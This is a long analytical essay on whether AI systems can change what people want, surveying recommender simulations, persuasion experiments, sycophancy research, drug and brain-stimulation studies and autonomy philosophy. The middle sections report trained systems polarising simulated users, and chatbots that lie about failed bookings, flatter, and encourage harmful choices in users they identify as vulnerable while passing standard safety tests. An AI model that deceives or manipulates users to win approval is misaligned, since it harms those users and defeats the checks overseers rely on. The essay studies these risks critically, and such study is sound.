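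People want to be able to correct an AI, but Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a safe process would need a great deal settled in advance. This is a particular problem if Chang is right that people create some of their goals by choosing. An AI is right to wait for Helen to decide whether to retrain as a doctor, but it can influence the goal it is waiting to learn unless she would decide the same way whatever it did.

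### Simulated recommender systems

An incentive to change people matters only if training produces a system that exploits it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with a simulated news service. Seeing an article always made a simulated user more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. A small neural network learned to predict which kind of article each user would click. It handled only one recommendation at a time, so it had no obvious incentive to change users' interests for later gain.

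The researchers then added population-based training, in which 20 copies of a system learned in parallel and, every ten steps, copies of the best fifth replaced the worst fifth. The recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Success was still defined as accurate prediction, but copies that made their users more predictable probably scored better later, so they were kept. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only in systems with an accuracy above about 60 per cent, and it caused less change at lower accuracies.

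This makes short-sighted AI less reassuring. A company that tests several versions of an app and keeps whichever retains the most users is selecting in a similar way, even if no version plans ahead.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the effect by moving the copies between groups of users, so that no copy would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in two simpler tests but not in the news service.

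Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that planned ahead. It recommended 30 articles to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point for every click. A moderately left-wing user began with a 30 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article, 25 per cent for a centrist one and 10 per cent for a right-wing one. The researchers assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side made users more attached to their own, an effect that some studies of social media have found.

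The recommender learned a strategy with three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users mostly left-wing and centrist articles, apparently to learn their views. In the second quarter, it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked but which pushed them further left. It spent the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users. No article it could show would shift the centrist's opinions, so it mostly recommended centrist articles.

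Polarising users earned the recommender little more reward than a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source. Yet the recommender kept learning to polarise users when the researchers repeated the training. It also used the strategy on types of user that were absent from its training.

The simulated users in both experiments were just a few numbers that changed according to rules the researchers wrote, so the results can't show how easily a news feed changes a real person's politics. But they show that if people can be changed in these ways, ordinary training methods can produce a system that changes them without anyone intending it.

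### Chatbots trained for a thumbs-up

A chatbot has more ways to influence people than a news feed does, because it can argue, flatter and lie. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from users simulated by language models. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to produce more of what had received a thumbs-up and less of what had received a thumbs-down.

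The experiments covered four situations. In one, users asked the chatbot to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed with an error they couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Users who asked about politics got strong agreement, however extreme their views. In therapy-like conversations, users who wanted to return to drugs or violence got encouragement. When users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking, the chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made them much more likely to try it. Most of this behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

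Most people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse, so the researchers repeated the therapy test with only 2 per cent of users rewarding such encouragement. Each conversation began with background about the user, which suggested that this minority were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise such users and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The harm would barely have shown up in an average over all users. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model scored about the same as before training.

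The researchers also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before answering. This reasoning nearly always described harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answers, so this is weak evidence about motives. But it shows that someone looking for signs of ill will in a model's reasoning could easily miss the problem.

The experiment is better evidence that training can corrupt a chatbot than that a chatbot can change people's goals. In the therapy conversations, the users already wanted the harmful thing. The undecided users come closest to Helen's case, but Williams and colleagues arranged for them to enjoy the harmful choice and then rate the chatbot more highly, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. They also tested no real users, partly because exposing people to such advice would have been unethical.

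Batu El and James Zou later found a similar pattern in "Moloch's Bargain" (2025), where they trained models to compete for customers, votes and social media attention among simulated audiences. A 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 per cent increase in social media engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou measured what the models wrote, so these figures don't show whether the audiences' wants would have changed.

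The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows that training on real users' ratings can have a milder effect of the same kind. OpenAI later said its usual evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. This is consistent with Williams and colleagues' finding that standard tests can miss the damage.

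### What each remedy would do for the novel

If the AI scored the outcomes by Helen's first-day goals, it would choose the novel by 40 points to 2. But if she decided on the fourth day, after a long talk with a friend, that her story would work better as a play, the AI would keep promoting the novel and might try to talk her out of the play. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise the same objection to a recommender that relies on a fixed model of each user's tastes, since it would still show little about politics to someone who had become interested in it independently. The AI could update its record of Helen's goals every few days, and it would then recognize her decision to write a play. But it would also record a taste for videos as her new goal, even if the AI had produced that taste.

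In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose removing the AI's incentive to change people while still letting it respond when they change. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by manipulating it, as with a person's political beliefs. The AI counts only the rewards that its actions produce without going through the delicate part. When it evaluated the video plan, it would calculate Helen's satisfaction as if her tastes had developed in some default way, such as staying the same. The eight days of videos would be worth nothing, and the plan would earn 2.

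They illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The quick path is worth 10 points and the long path is worth 1, but a person is blocking the quick path. An ordinary learning system pushes the person into a river and takes the quick path. A robot with a path-specific objective gains nothing by pushing, because it evaluates the quick path as though the person were still there, so it goes the long way. If the person has fallen in by accident, though, it takes the quick path. In the same way, Helen's AI would have no reason to talk her out of the play and would start helping her write it.

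The same flexibility also allows unintended changes. Suppose the AI sends Helen short videos about plot and dialogue because they improve her chapters, and she gradually comes to prefer videos to writing. The AI wasn't trying to change her taste, but its objective gives it no reason to prevent the change, and afterwards it would serve the new taste. Farquhar and colleagues found such drift when they tried their method on the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. The method slowed the change in users' interests with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. But some change remained, and even completely random recommendations caused some, because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw.

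The method also needs an estimate of how Helen's tastes would have developed by default. Experiments alone can't establish that beyond a single step, so the designers have to rely on a simulation or on assumptions.

A penalty for changing Helen's goals would discourage both accidental and deliberate influence. The AI would compare how her goals developed with how they would have developed without it, and lose points for any difference. The penalty would have to exceed 34 points, because that is the video plan's lead. If the AI lost only 30, it would still choose the videos, by 44 to 40. But a penalty that large might also keep the AI from recommending a book that could change her mind about farming.

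It is also hard to say what Helen would have been like without the AI. Left alone with her phone, she might have drifted into watching videos anyway, and that drift would then be treated as natural because it was part of the baseline. "Without the AI" could also mean with a different AI, or with a human editor. If the AI had been part of her mind for twenty years, the question might have no sensible answer. A strict rule can also paralyse the AI. When Carroll and colleagues required an AI to leave people's preferences exactly as they would otherwise have been, doing nothing was the only acceptable policy in most of their examples.

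They suggest another use for the baseline, a rule that allows influence if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would be at least as well off with the AI as without it. Suppose Helen would rate writing alone at 2 points a day, or 20 in total. The video plan earns only 2 points by her original goals, so the rule forbids it. Helping with the novel earns 40, and the rule would allow it if the video-loving Helen didn't care whether she had help with a book that no longer interested her. But if she would find the help irritating, she would be worse off with the AI than without it, and the rule would forbid the help even though that version of her need never exist.

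Developers could also stop training on users' approval, so the AI would get no reward for raising Helen's ratings from 4 to 9. Paid raters are harder to exploit individually, since a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer, but Williams and colleagues expect it to learn tricks that work on raters in general. The AI could satisfy a more objective measure, such as pages written, by writing the novel itself. Helen's ratings also contain information she would want the AI to have. If she hated its suggestions, a system that ignored her satisfaction might keep making them.

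Developers also have reasons to resist. Thumbs-up ratings are free, and satisfied users come back. As a direction for research, Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a compromise in which the part of a recommender that represents the user's interest doesn't plan ahead, while other parts plan on behalf of people such as article writers. The earlier result with population-based training suggests that a company would also have to be careful how it chose between versions.

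A partial fix is to keep the ratings but filter out harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to do this. The filtering reduced the damage in some situations, but in the booking test the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk people out of them, which was harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples helped little, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. In the therapy test, these examples improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but left its harmful behaviour largely unchanged.

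Finally, Helen could protect herself with information that the AI doesn't control. Before her holiday, she could write down what she hoped to get out of it and give the letter to a friend to read to her on the fifth day. An independent log of what the AI had shown her would also help, because she might find that the videos began before she had any interest in them. None of this would change what the AI was trying to do, but it would give her a chance to notice and object.

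This protection takes time, and her friend may have wishes of his own about what she writes. It also depends on her still caring. By the fifth day she may listen to the letter, agree that she has changed and go back to her videos. It would be better for the friend to call on the second day, when the interruptions still annoy her. In a merged mind, even the letter might not be enough, because if the AI also supplied her memories, she might not recognise the person who wrote it.

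## Evidence that conversation, drugs and brain stimulation change what people want

Researchers have also run many experiments on real people instead of simulated users, but most of them measured something other than a goal.

Suppose an AI talks to Helen about malaria. Her beliefs may change, so that she thinks bed nets work better than she did before. Her attitudes may change, such as how strongly she supports or opposes spending more on foreign aid. She may make a different choice and give £10 to a charity. Or her goals may change, so that she leaves the hospital to spend the rest of her career fighting the disease.

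Attitudes and choices can change while goals stay the same. In Hume's example, a man stops wanting a fruit once he learns he was wrong about its taste. Helen might give £10 because she has always wanted fewer children to fall ill and has just found out how to help. If an experiment records only the £10, researchers can't tell whether she wants anything new.

### Political opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three of its four experiments measured attitudes. Each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A comparison group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers and 56 elite debaters,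 four of them world champions, who competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

Relative to the comparison group, the AI systems moved people about 14 points towards the proposal, the debaters about 8 and the online workers about 5. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

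The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims, and people could hardly tell which claims were false.

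So the AI probably changed people's opinions largely by changing what they believed about the facts, whether or not those beliefs were true. That matters a great deal for politics, but someone who comes to support a housing policy after reading the AI's claims about it (37 on average) may still care about the same things as before.

### Donations and purchases

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a real £1 bonus, a sum few people have strong feelings about, and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and some to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. A comparison group talked to an AI about another subject. Talking to Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence over the comparison group, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

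Changing people's behaviour may also take different skills from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 people and measured outcomes that included signing real petitions and giving to charity. They found no evidence that the AI conversations with the largest effects on attitudes also had the largest effects on behaviour. Supplying information changed attitudes, but they found no sign that it changed behaviour.

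Shopping choices seem easy to shift. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly marked one product in five as sponsored, then had people choose a product with a chatbot's help. Random choice would produce a sponsored pick about 20 per cent of the time. When the chatbot promoted the sponsored products, 55.5 per cent of people picked one, even though the researchers had labelled the products and warned people about the promotion. This is a large effect on a choice, but weak evidence that chatbots can change goals, because a person who wants a good product and can't easily tell five of them apart has no firm preference to overcome.

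AI advice made no detectable difference to a larger decision when nobody told the AI to persuade. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some of the 572 participants acted as advisers. People who discussed the decision with ChatGPT gave an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 for those who discussed it with another participant and £30.40 for those who got no advice. These differences were small enough to be chance. People had rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice, so how convinced they felt was a poor predictor of what they did.

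The AI may have had no effect because it adapted to the person it was advising. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, its suggestions averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. But the study couldn't rule out a modest effect. Its results are compatible with anything from a cut of about £10 to an increase of about £1 from AI advice, compared with no advice.

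The contrast with the Save the Children experiment suggests that an AI's aim matters as much as its skill, though the two studies also differed in other ways. Training that rewards an AI for people's approval or purchases could give it an aim without any instruction.

### Writing assistants and thinking partners

An AI can also influence people while helping them with something else. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

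Later experiments found the same with more contentious topics. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments, with 2,582 participants, in which an assistant suggested ways to complete people's sentences and their attitudes moved towards the assistant's side. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, though this figure comes from a news summary and is less certain than the finding itself. The same summary says that the shift occurred even in people who didn't accept the suggested text, and that warnings about bias hardly reduced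 it.

These are attitudes again, and people reported them just after writing about the subject. Someone who has spent ten minutes typing arguments against the death penalty may report a stronger view than they would hold the following week.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) came much closer to measuring goals. It used a standard questionnaire about what matters to people in life, covering 19 values. In each of three rounds, 200 American adults read a stranger's real dilemma, wrote advice and filled in a version of the questionnaire. In the second round, three-quarters of them first talked through the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The rest read a fixed text compiled from the same three models. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything, in instructions that named no values.

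The people who had chatted then gave more weight to personal values, such as success and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and helping others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small to medium. All three chatbots shifted people's values in about the same direction, and people's ratings of the chatbot did not predict the size of the shift.

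Nobody in this experiment tried to persuade anyone, which makes the result more worrying than its size suggests. But no group discussed the dilemma with another person, so the shift may come simply from talking a problem through. The questionnaire also measured how people ranked their values at that moment. Rahman and colleagues distinguish this from a person's underlying values, which usually change over years.

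### Moral judgements

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. For four other cases, they discussed neutral subjects with a second chatbot. The first chatbot argued for leniency if a person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

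Ratings became about half a point more lenient when the chatbot steered people towards leniency, and 1.25 points stricter when it steered them towards strictness. Average ratings of the other cases didn't change. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants didn't notice the influence.

The design makes the result hard to interpret. People who give an extreme rating once tend by chance to give a more moderate one the next time, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so this drift could look like the chatbot's effect. The comparison cases had an average rating of 5.4, near the middle of the scale, so upward and downward drift among them could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but a sample of 53 people, only 26 of whom had a case in the stricter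 group, is weak evidence for a claim about core moral values. The chatbot's effect on how severely people wanted to punish the same acts was also small and inconsistent. The chatbot influenced how people judged particular stories, but the study doesn't show that they behaved differently or wanted different things.

### How long the effects last

Several of these studies tested people again:

| Study | What it measured | Straight after | Later |
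|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion of a policy, 0 to 100 | +12.9 | +1.9 after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Gift from a £1 bonus | +21p | No detectable effect after about 4.5 months |
| Rahman and colleagues | Weight on personal over social values | +0.31 to +0.43 | Near zero by the next task |
| Teng and colleagues | Immorality rating, pushed towards strictness | +1.25 | +1.48 after about two weeks |
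| Teng and colleagues | Immorality rating, pushed towards leniency | −0.50 | −0.67 after about two weeks |

The figure of 12.9 is slightly lower than the earlier 14 because it includes only conversations with people who answered the follow-up survey. About 85 per cent of the effect on opinions had gone by the follow-up. The human persuaders' effect also faded, from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the value study, the effect had largely disappeared as soon as people moved on to another dilemma. The moral ratings are the exception to this fading, and they come from the smallest sample.

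Because the effect fades, one conversation is less likely to change a person permanently, but it could still affect a decision made only once. If Mayor Helen's AI moved her opinion of the blood-pressure scheme by 13 points on the afternoon she approved it, the town would have the scheme whatever she thought ten months later. An AI that talks to her every day could also renew the effect whenever it faded. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

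### Flattery and the wish to come back

Flattery appears to make people more willing to return to an AI. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had about 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI, which told them what they wanted to hear, or a non-sycophantic one. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves 1.06 points more in the right and 0.51 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were 0.51 points more willing to use it again.

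Someone who decides not to apologise after such a conversation may still want to be a good friend. The conversation changed their view of who was at fault and their stated intentions, but the experiment did not record whether anyone apologised. The increased willingness to return is closer to a new want.

Maier and colleagues also found sycophancy in their lottery study, where 87 per cent of the AI advisers endorsed what the person was inclined to do, compared with 47 per cent of the human advisers. Participants also rated advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative. But the flattery had no detectable effect on how much participants gave, perhaps because it confirmed decisions they had already made.

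*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest experiment on people's wish for AI conversation. Working with OpenAI, the researchers had 981 people talk to an AI for five minutes a day for 28 days. Some had personal conversations, some had impersonal ones and some could talk about anything. Only people whose conversations turned personal came to prefer discussing personal matters with an AI and became less inclined to discuss them with a human. In two shorter experiments, a single five-minute conversation about an emotional experience made people more willing to choose an AI next time, even when they had asked for a human and been disappointed.

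This is probably the best evidence that talking to an AI can change a preference. Part of the change may be ordinary learning, like trying a new restaurant and finding that the food is good. That wouldn't explain why people also turned away from other humans, unless the AI made conversations with them seem worse by comparison. For Helen, the change could matter more than a shift in her politics. An evening with the AI might leave her less inclined to take the three-hour train to see her ill friend, even though she would still say that friendship was important.

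*Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes about their health, careers or relationships and later reported following its advice. Luettgau and colleagues found that this did not improve the participants' well-being. In another experiment that *Tailored to you* cites, people were much less likely to adopt moral advice from an AI when it came with bad reasons.

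### Real conversations with Claude

Experiments can't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, led the study. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read and classify the conversations. They looked for conversations that might leave people with false beliefs, and for ones in which people handed their moral judgements to the AI or let it make decisions that depended on their own values.

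About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, typically because the AI enthusiastically agreed with a suspicion or a grand idea that the user already had. Severe cases of users handing over moral judgements or decisions to the AI were rarer, though each kind occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1 per cent of those about software.

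These rates describe what a conversation could do to someone. Signs that it had happened were less common. People appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720 in the sample. In another 0.018 per cent, or about 270, they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then regretted it and complained that "it wasn't me". These cases are disturbing, but the regret is evidence that these people's values had survived.

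Sharma and colleagues detected no case in this sample where the AI had actually distorted someone's value judgements. But their method relied on people expressing regret or resentment in the same conversation, so it could hardly have detected a case where someone had fully adopted new values and felt neither. In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the classifier seems to have flagged some cases of actual distortion, and users rated them poorly.

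The study is also limited to one company's product. It doesn't follow users from one conversation to the next, and it has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these people would have sent an equally regrettable message on a friend's advice. The classifier's ratings were usually close to those of human reviewers, but it made mistakes. Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, which could reflect changes in the models, in who used them or in who left ratings.

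Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. We would expect this if people enjoy flattery at the time, and it makes simulated experiments on training for approval seem less artificial. It doesn't show that Anthropic's training encourages potentially harmful responses. The researchers tested a model of the kind Anthropic uses to judge answers in training, and it neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged such responses.

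### Drugs that strengthen a drive

The evidence that drugs change motivation is much older and includes people who took them for years. Doctors prescribe dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine in the brain, mainly for Parkinson's disease. Some patients who take them develop impulse-control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour.

The best-known survey, by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010), assessed 3,090 Parkinson's patients in the United States and Canada. It found at least one impulse control disorder in 17.1 per cent of patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9 per cent of those who weren't. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found a similar gap among 470 patients in Luxembourg, with 15.4 per cent of those on agonists affected and 6.9 per cent of the others. If the drugs caused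 the whole difference in the Luxembourg study, they produced a disorder in about one in twelve of the patients who took them.

Other estimates vary widely. Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021), in *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*, reviewed recent studies and found rates among Parkinson's patients from 2.6 to 34.8 per cent. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, about 45 per cent of patients reported at least one impulsive behaviour, but that figure includes excessive devotion to a hobby. Much of the variation probably comes from how researchers distinguish a strong interest from a disorder.

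None of these studies assigned the drugs at random, so patients on agonists might have differed from the rest to begin with. Several findings still suggest that the drugs contribute to impulse control disorders. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study, compared 613 patients with 179 people without the disease. It found the disorders in 12.7 per cent of patients and 1.6 per cent of the others, and the risk rose with the dose of the agonist. Binck and colleagues followed 156 patients for two years, and the disorders became more common among those on agonists. In the PRISM survey, most of the behaviours were more common in people taking the drugs than in people who had stopped. Weintraub and colleagues reported in 2013 that newly diagnosed, untreated patients showed such symptoms about as often as healthy people, which suggests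 that the disease alone doesn't cause them.

Surveys like these measure behaviour, but the behaviour reflects a drive in a way that a £1 donation doesn't. People gamble away savings they meant to keep, though nobody has argued them into it. This fits Robinson and Berridge's account of "wanting" fairly well.

The drugs are a very imprecise way to redirect someone, however. In the PRISM survey, 23 per cent of patients reported binge eating, 15 per cent compulsive shopping, 12 per cent hypersexuality and 4 per cent compulsive gambling. An agonist doesn't determine which compulsion a patient develops, so that must depend on their history, personality and what is available. In the Spanish study, patients with a disorder were more likely to have had an impulsive personality before they fell ill. A doctor who wanted to turn Helen into a gambler could raise the odds slightly by prescribing the drug,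 but she might well become a compulsive shopper instead.

### Electrodes in the reward system

Deep brain stimulation targets a smaller area of the brain than a drug does. A surgeon places thin electrodes deep in the brain, and a battery in the chest sends pulses through them. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and occasionally for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people have intrusive thoughts and feel driven to repeat certain actions.

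*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a 60-year-old man who received stimulation of the nucleus accumbens for obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never been very interested in music. Some months after the operation, he happened to hear a Johnny Cash song, and from then on he listened to almost nothing but Cash and never tired of him. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to the music he had liked before.

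This is a single case with no comparison group, and people sometimes take to a new singer in middle age without surgery. Coincidence is less likely because his old taste returned when the stimulation stopped, and the electrodes were in an area that responds to music. If the stimulation was responsible, it changed a real preference for as long as it continued. But his doctors hadn't tried to give him a taste for Johnny Cash and wouldn't have known how. The stimulation may have made music in general more rewarding, and he may have settled on Cash by chance.

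Brain stimulation can affect more than taste. In one Parkinson's patient, it determined whether he was mentally competent to decide about his own treatment, which raises the question of which wishes should count, those he had with stimulation or those he had without it.

Experimenters have directed animals much more precisely. Sanjiv Talwar and colleagues (2002) steered rats by remote control through mazes, up ladders and across rubble. Each of the five rats had electrodes in the cortical areas that receive signals from the left and right whiskers, and another in the medial forebrain bundle, a reward pathway like the ones Olds's rats had pressed levers to stimulate. An operator at a laptop sent a pulse that felt like a touch on one side, then stimulated the reward pathway if the rat turned that way. After training, the rats followed these cues for up to an hour, even into brightly lit open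 spaces that rats normally avoid.

The rats turned left when touched on the left because turning left had brought a reward. They used their own skill to climb and balance, and the operator didn't move their legs. In Byrnes's terms, the operator had taken over part of the steering subsystem's job. This resembles the arrangement Musk describes, except that the reward signal came from somebody outside the brain.

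The experiment measured choices and depended on continual rewards, so it doesn't show that the rats acquired a lasting desire to climb ladders. The instructions about which way to turn were also very simple compared with a person's aims in life.

### Devices that read the brain and respond

Talwar's operator watched the rat and decided when to send a pulse. A closed-loop device does both automatically, recording brain activity and adjusting its stimulation in response. Doctors already use such devices. In 2013, American regulators approved NeuroPace's epilepsy implant, which detects the electrical signs of an approaching seizure and sends pulses to interrupt it. In February 2025, they approved a Medtronic system for Parkinson's disease that tracks a brain rhythm linked to symptoms and raises or lowers the stimulation accordingly.

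These products treat seizures and movement problems, but a few experiments have used the same principle on mood and appetite. Katherine Scangos and colleagues (2021) treated one woman with severe depression. When they detected a pattern of activity in her amygdala that accompanied her symptoms, they responded with short bursts of stimulation to another part of her brain. Her depression lifted quickly. Rajat Shivacharan and colleagues (2022) implanted a device in the nucleus accumbens of two people with binge-eating disorder. The device stimulated the area when it detected a slow rhythm associated with craving. Over six months, both people had fewer episodes of uncontrolled eating and lost weight.

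With only one and two patients and no comparison groups, the studies can't show that the treatments work, since symptoms also vary without treatment. The eating study is still the closest existing example of a machine that detects a human want and acts on it directly. The device reduced a craving that the patients wanted to be rid of. Programmers set the target for such a device, so it won't necessarily be used for that purpose.

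The implants that Neuralink and Paradromics have tested for moving cursors and producing speech read signals from the cortex and send them to a computer. In those trials, anything that comes back reaches the person through their eyes and ears. Neuralink is also developing an implant called Blindsight, which would stimulate the visual cortex of blind people. If it works, it will give them simple visual impressions, such as points of light.

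Commercial devices can therefore alter brain activity, but only coarsely. An electrode for deep brain stimulation typically has four to eight contacts, each about a millimetre and a half long, and each pulse affects many thousands of neurons at once. Stimulation can make an area more or less active, and so relieve a tremor, alter a mood or strengthen a craving. No existing device can insert a particular belief, or a wish to retrain as a doctor. Nobody knows which connections in Helen's brain would have to change for her to have that wish, and the pattern would differ in somebody else.

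### What it would take to show a change in someone's deepest aims

To show convincingly that an AI can lastingly redirect a person's deepest aims, researchers would have to randomly assign people either an AI that favoured a certain way of life or a similar one that didn't. They would then track how people spent their time and money in several parts of their lives, and check again months after they stopped using the AI. They would also have to separate changes in what people cared about from the effects of learning new facts.

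No study described here meets that standard, and most weren't designed to. Rahman and colleagues asked about values, but the effect was nearly gone by the next task. Teng and colleagues found a change that lasted two weeks, but it was in ratings of short stories. Shi and colleagues followed people for a month and measured a real but fairly narrow preference. Hackenburg and colleagues have by far the strongest evidence that AI can change minds, but it concerns opinions about policies and gifts of less than a pound. A drug or an electrode changed how strongly the patients wanted things, sometimes with ruinous results, but their doctors did not and could not choose the new want.

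This gap in the evidence, however, is a poor reason to be confident that AI cannot change people's deepest aims. The conversations in these experiments lasted minutes, whereas some people already talk to an AI for hours every week, and ethics committees are unlikely to approve a serious attempt to give someone a new purpose in life. People's deepest aims do change under the influence of others, through religious conversion, marriage or a good teacher. Rahman and colleagues also mention a 30-minute exercise, designed by psychologists and involving no AI, that still had a detectable effect on people's reported values four weeks later. An AI that knew Helen well and talked to her every day for years could very likely do at least as much. But the claim that it could replace what she lives for is, for now, a long extrapolation from a 13-point change of opinion that mostly wore off.

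## When a changed goal is still the person's own

If an AI changed what Helen lives for, she would still have goals, and the AI could still serve them. A defender of Musk's analogy could say that her role had survived, because nobody chooses their first goals. Helen's parents brought her up to care about people who are ill, a good teacher got her interested in chemistry, and advertising may have contributed to her taste for crisps. If her goals are still her own after those influences, it isn't obvious why an AI's influence would stop them from being hers.

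Economists once had much the same argument about advertising. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith objected that producers can't justify their output by the wants it satisfies if they created those wants themselves. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn nearly all their wants from those around them, apart from the innate ones for food, shelter and sex. He argued that the desire for music or literature is no less worth satisfying because it was learned.

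Some philosophers go further and argue that people need the influence of others to govern themselves at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes Jennifer Nedelsky's view that relationships with "parents, teachers, friends, loved ones" make people autonomous, rather than isolation. A child who grew up without such influence would barely have a language for expressing goals, and those goals wouldn't be any more the child's own.

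The defence is right that a goal can be a person's own even though somebody else shaped it. But cults shape goals too, and few people would say that their members are simply living as they choose. Philosophers treat this as a question of autonomy, and they have proposed several ways to tell whether a shaped goal is still the person's own. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as governing oneself by motives that are in some sense one's own.

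### One change made in three ways

Suppose Helen, a pharmacist, has decided to retrain as a doctor. Her AI's makers reward it for keeping her satisfied, which is easier if she stays a pharmacist than if she becomes an exhausted medical student. A year later she has dropped the plan and is happy in her job. The AI could have brought this about in three ways.

An *arguing* AI tells her openly that it thinks she should stay. It gives its reasons, answers her objections and mentions the evidence on the other side.

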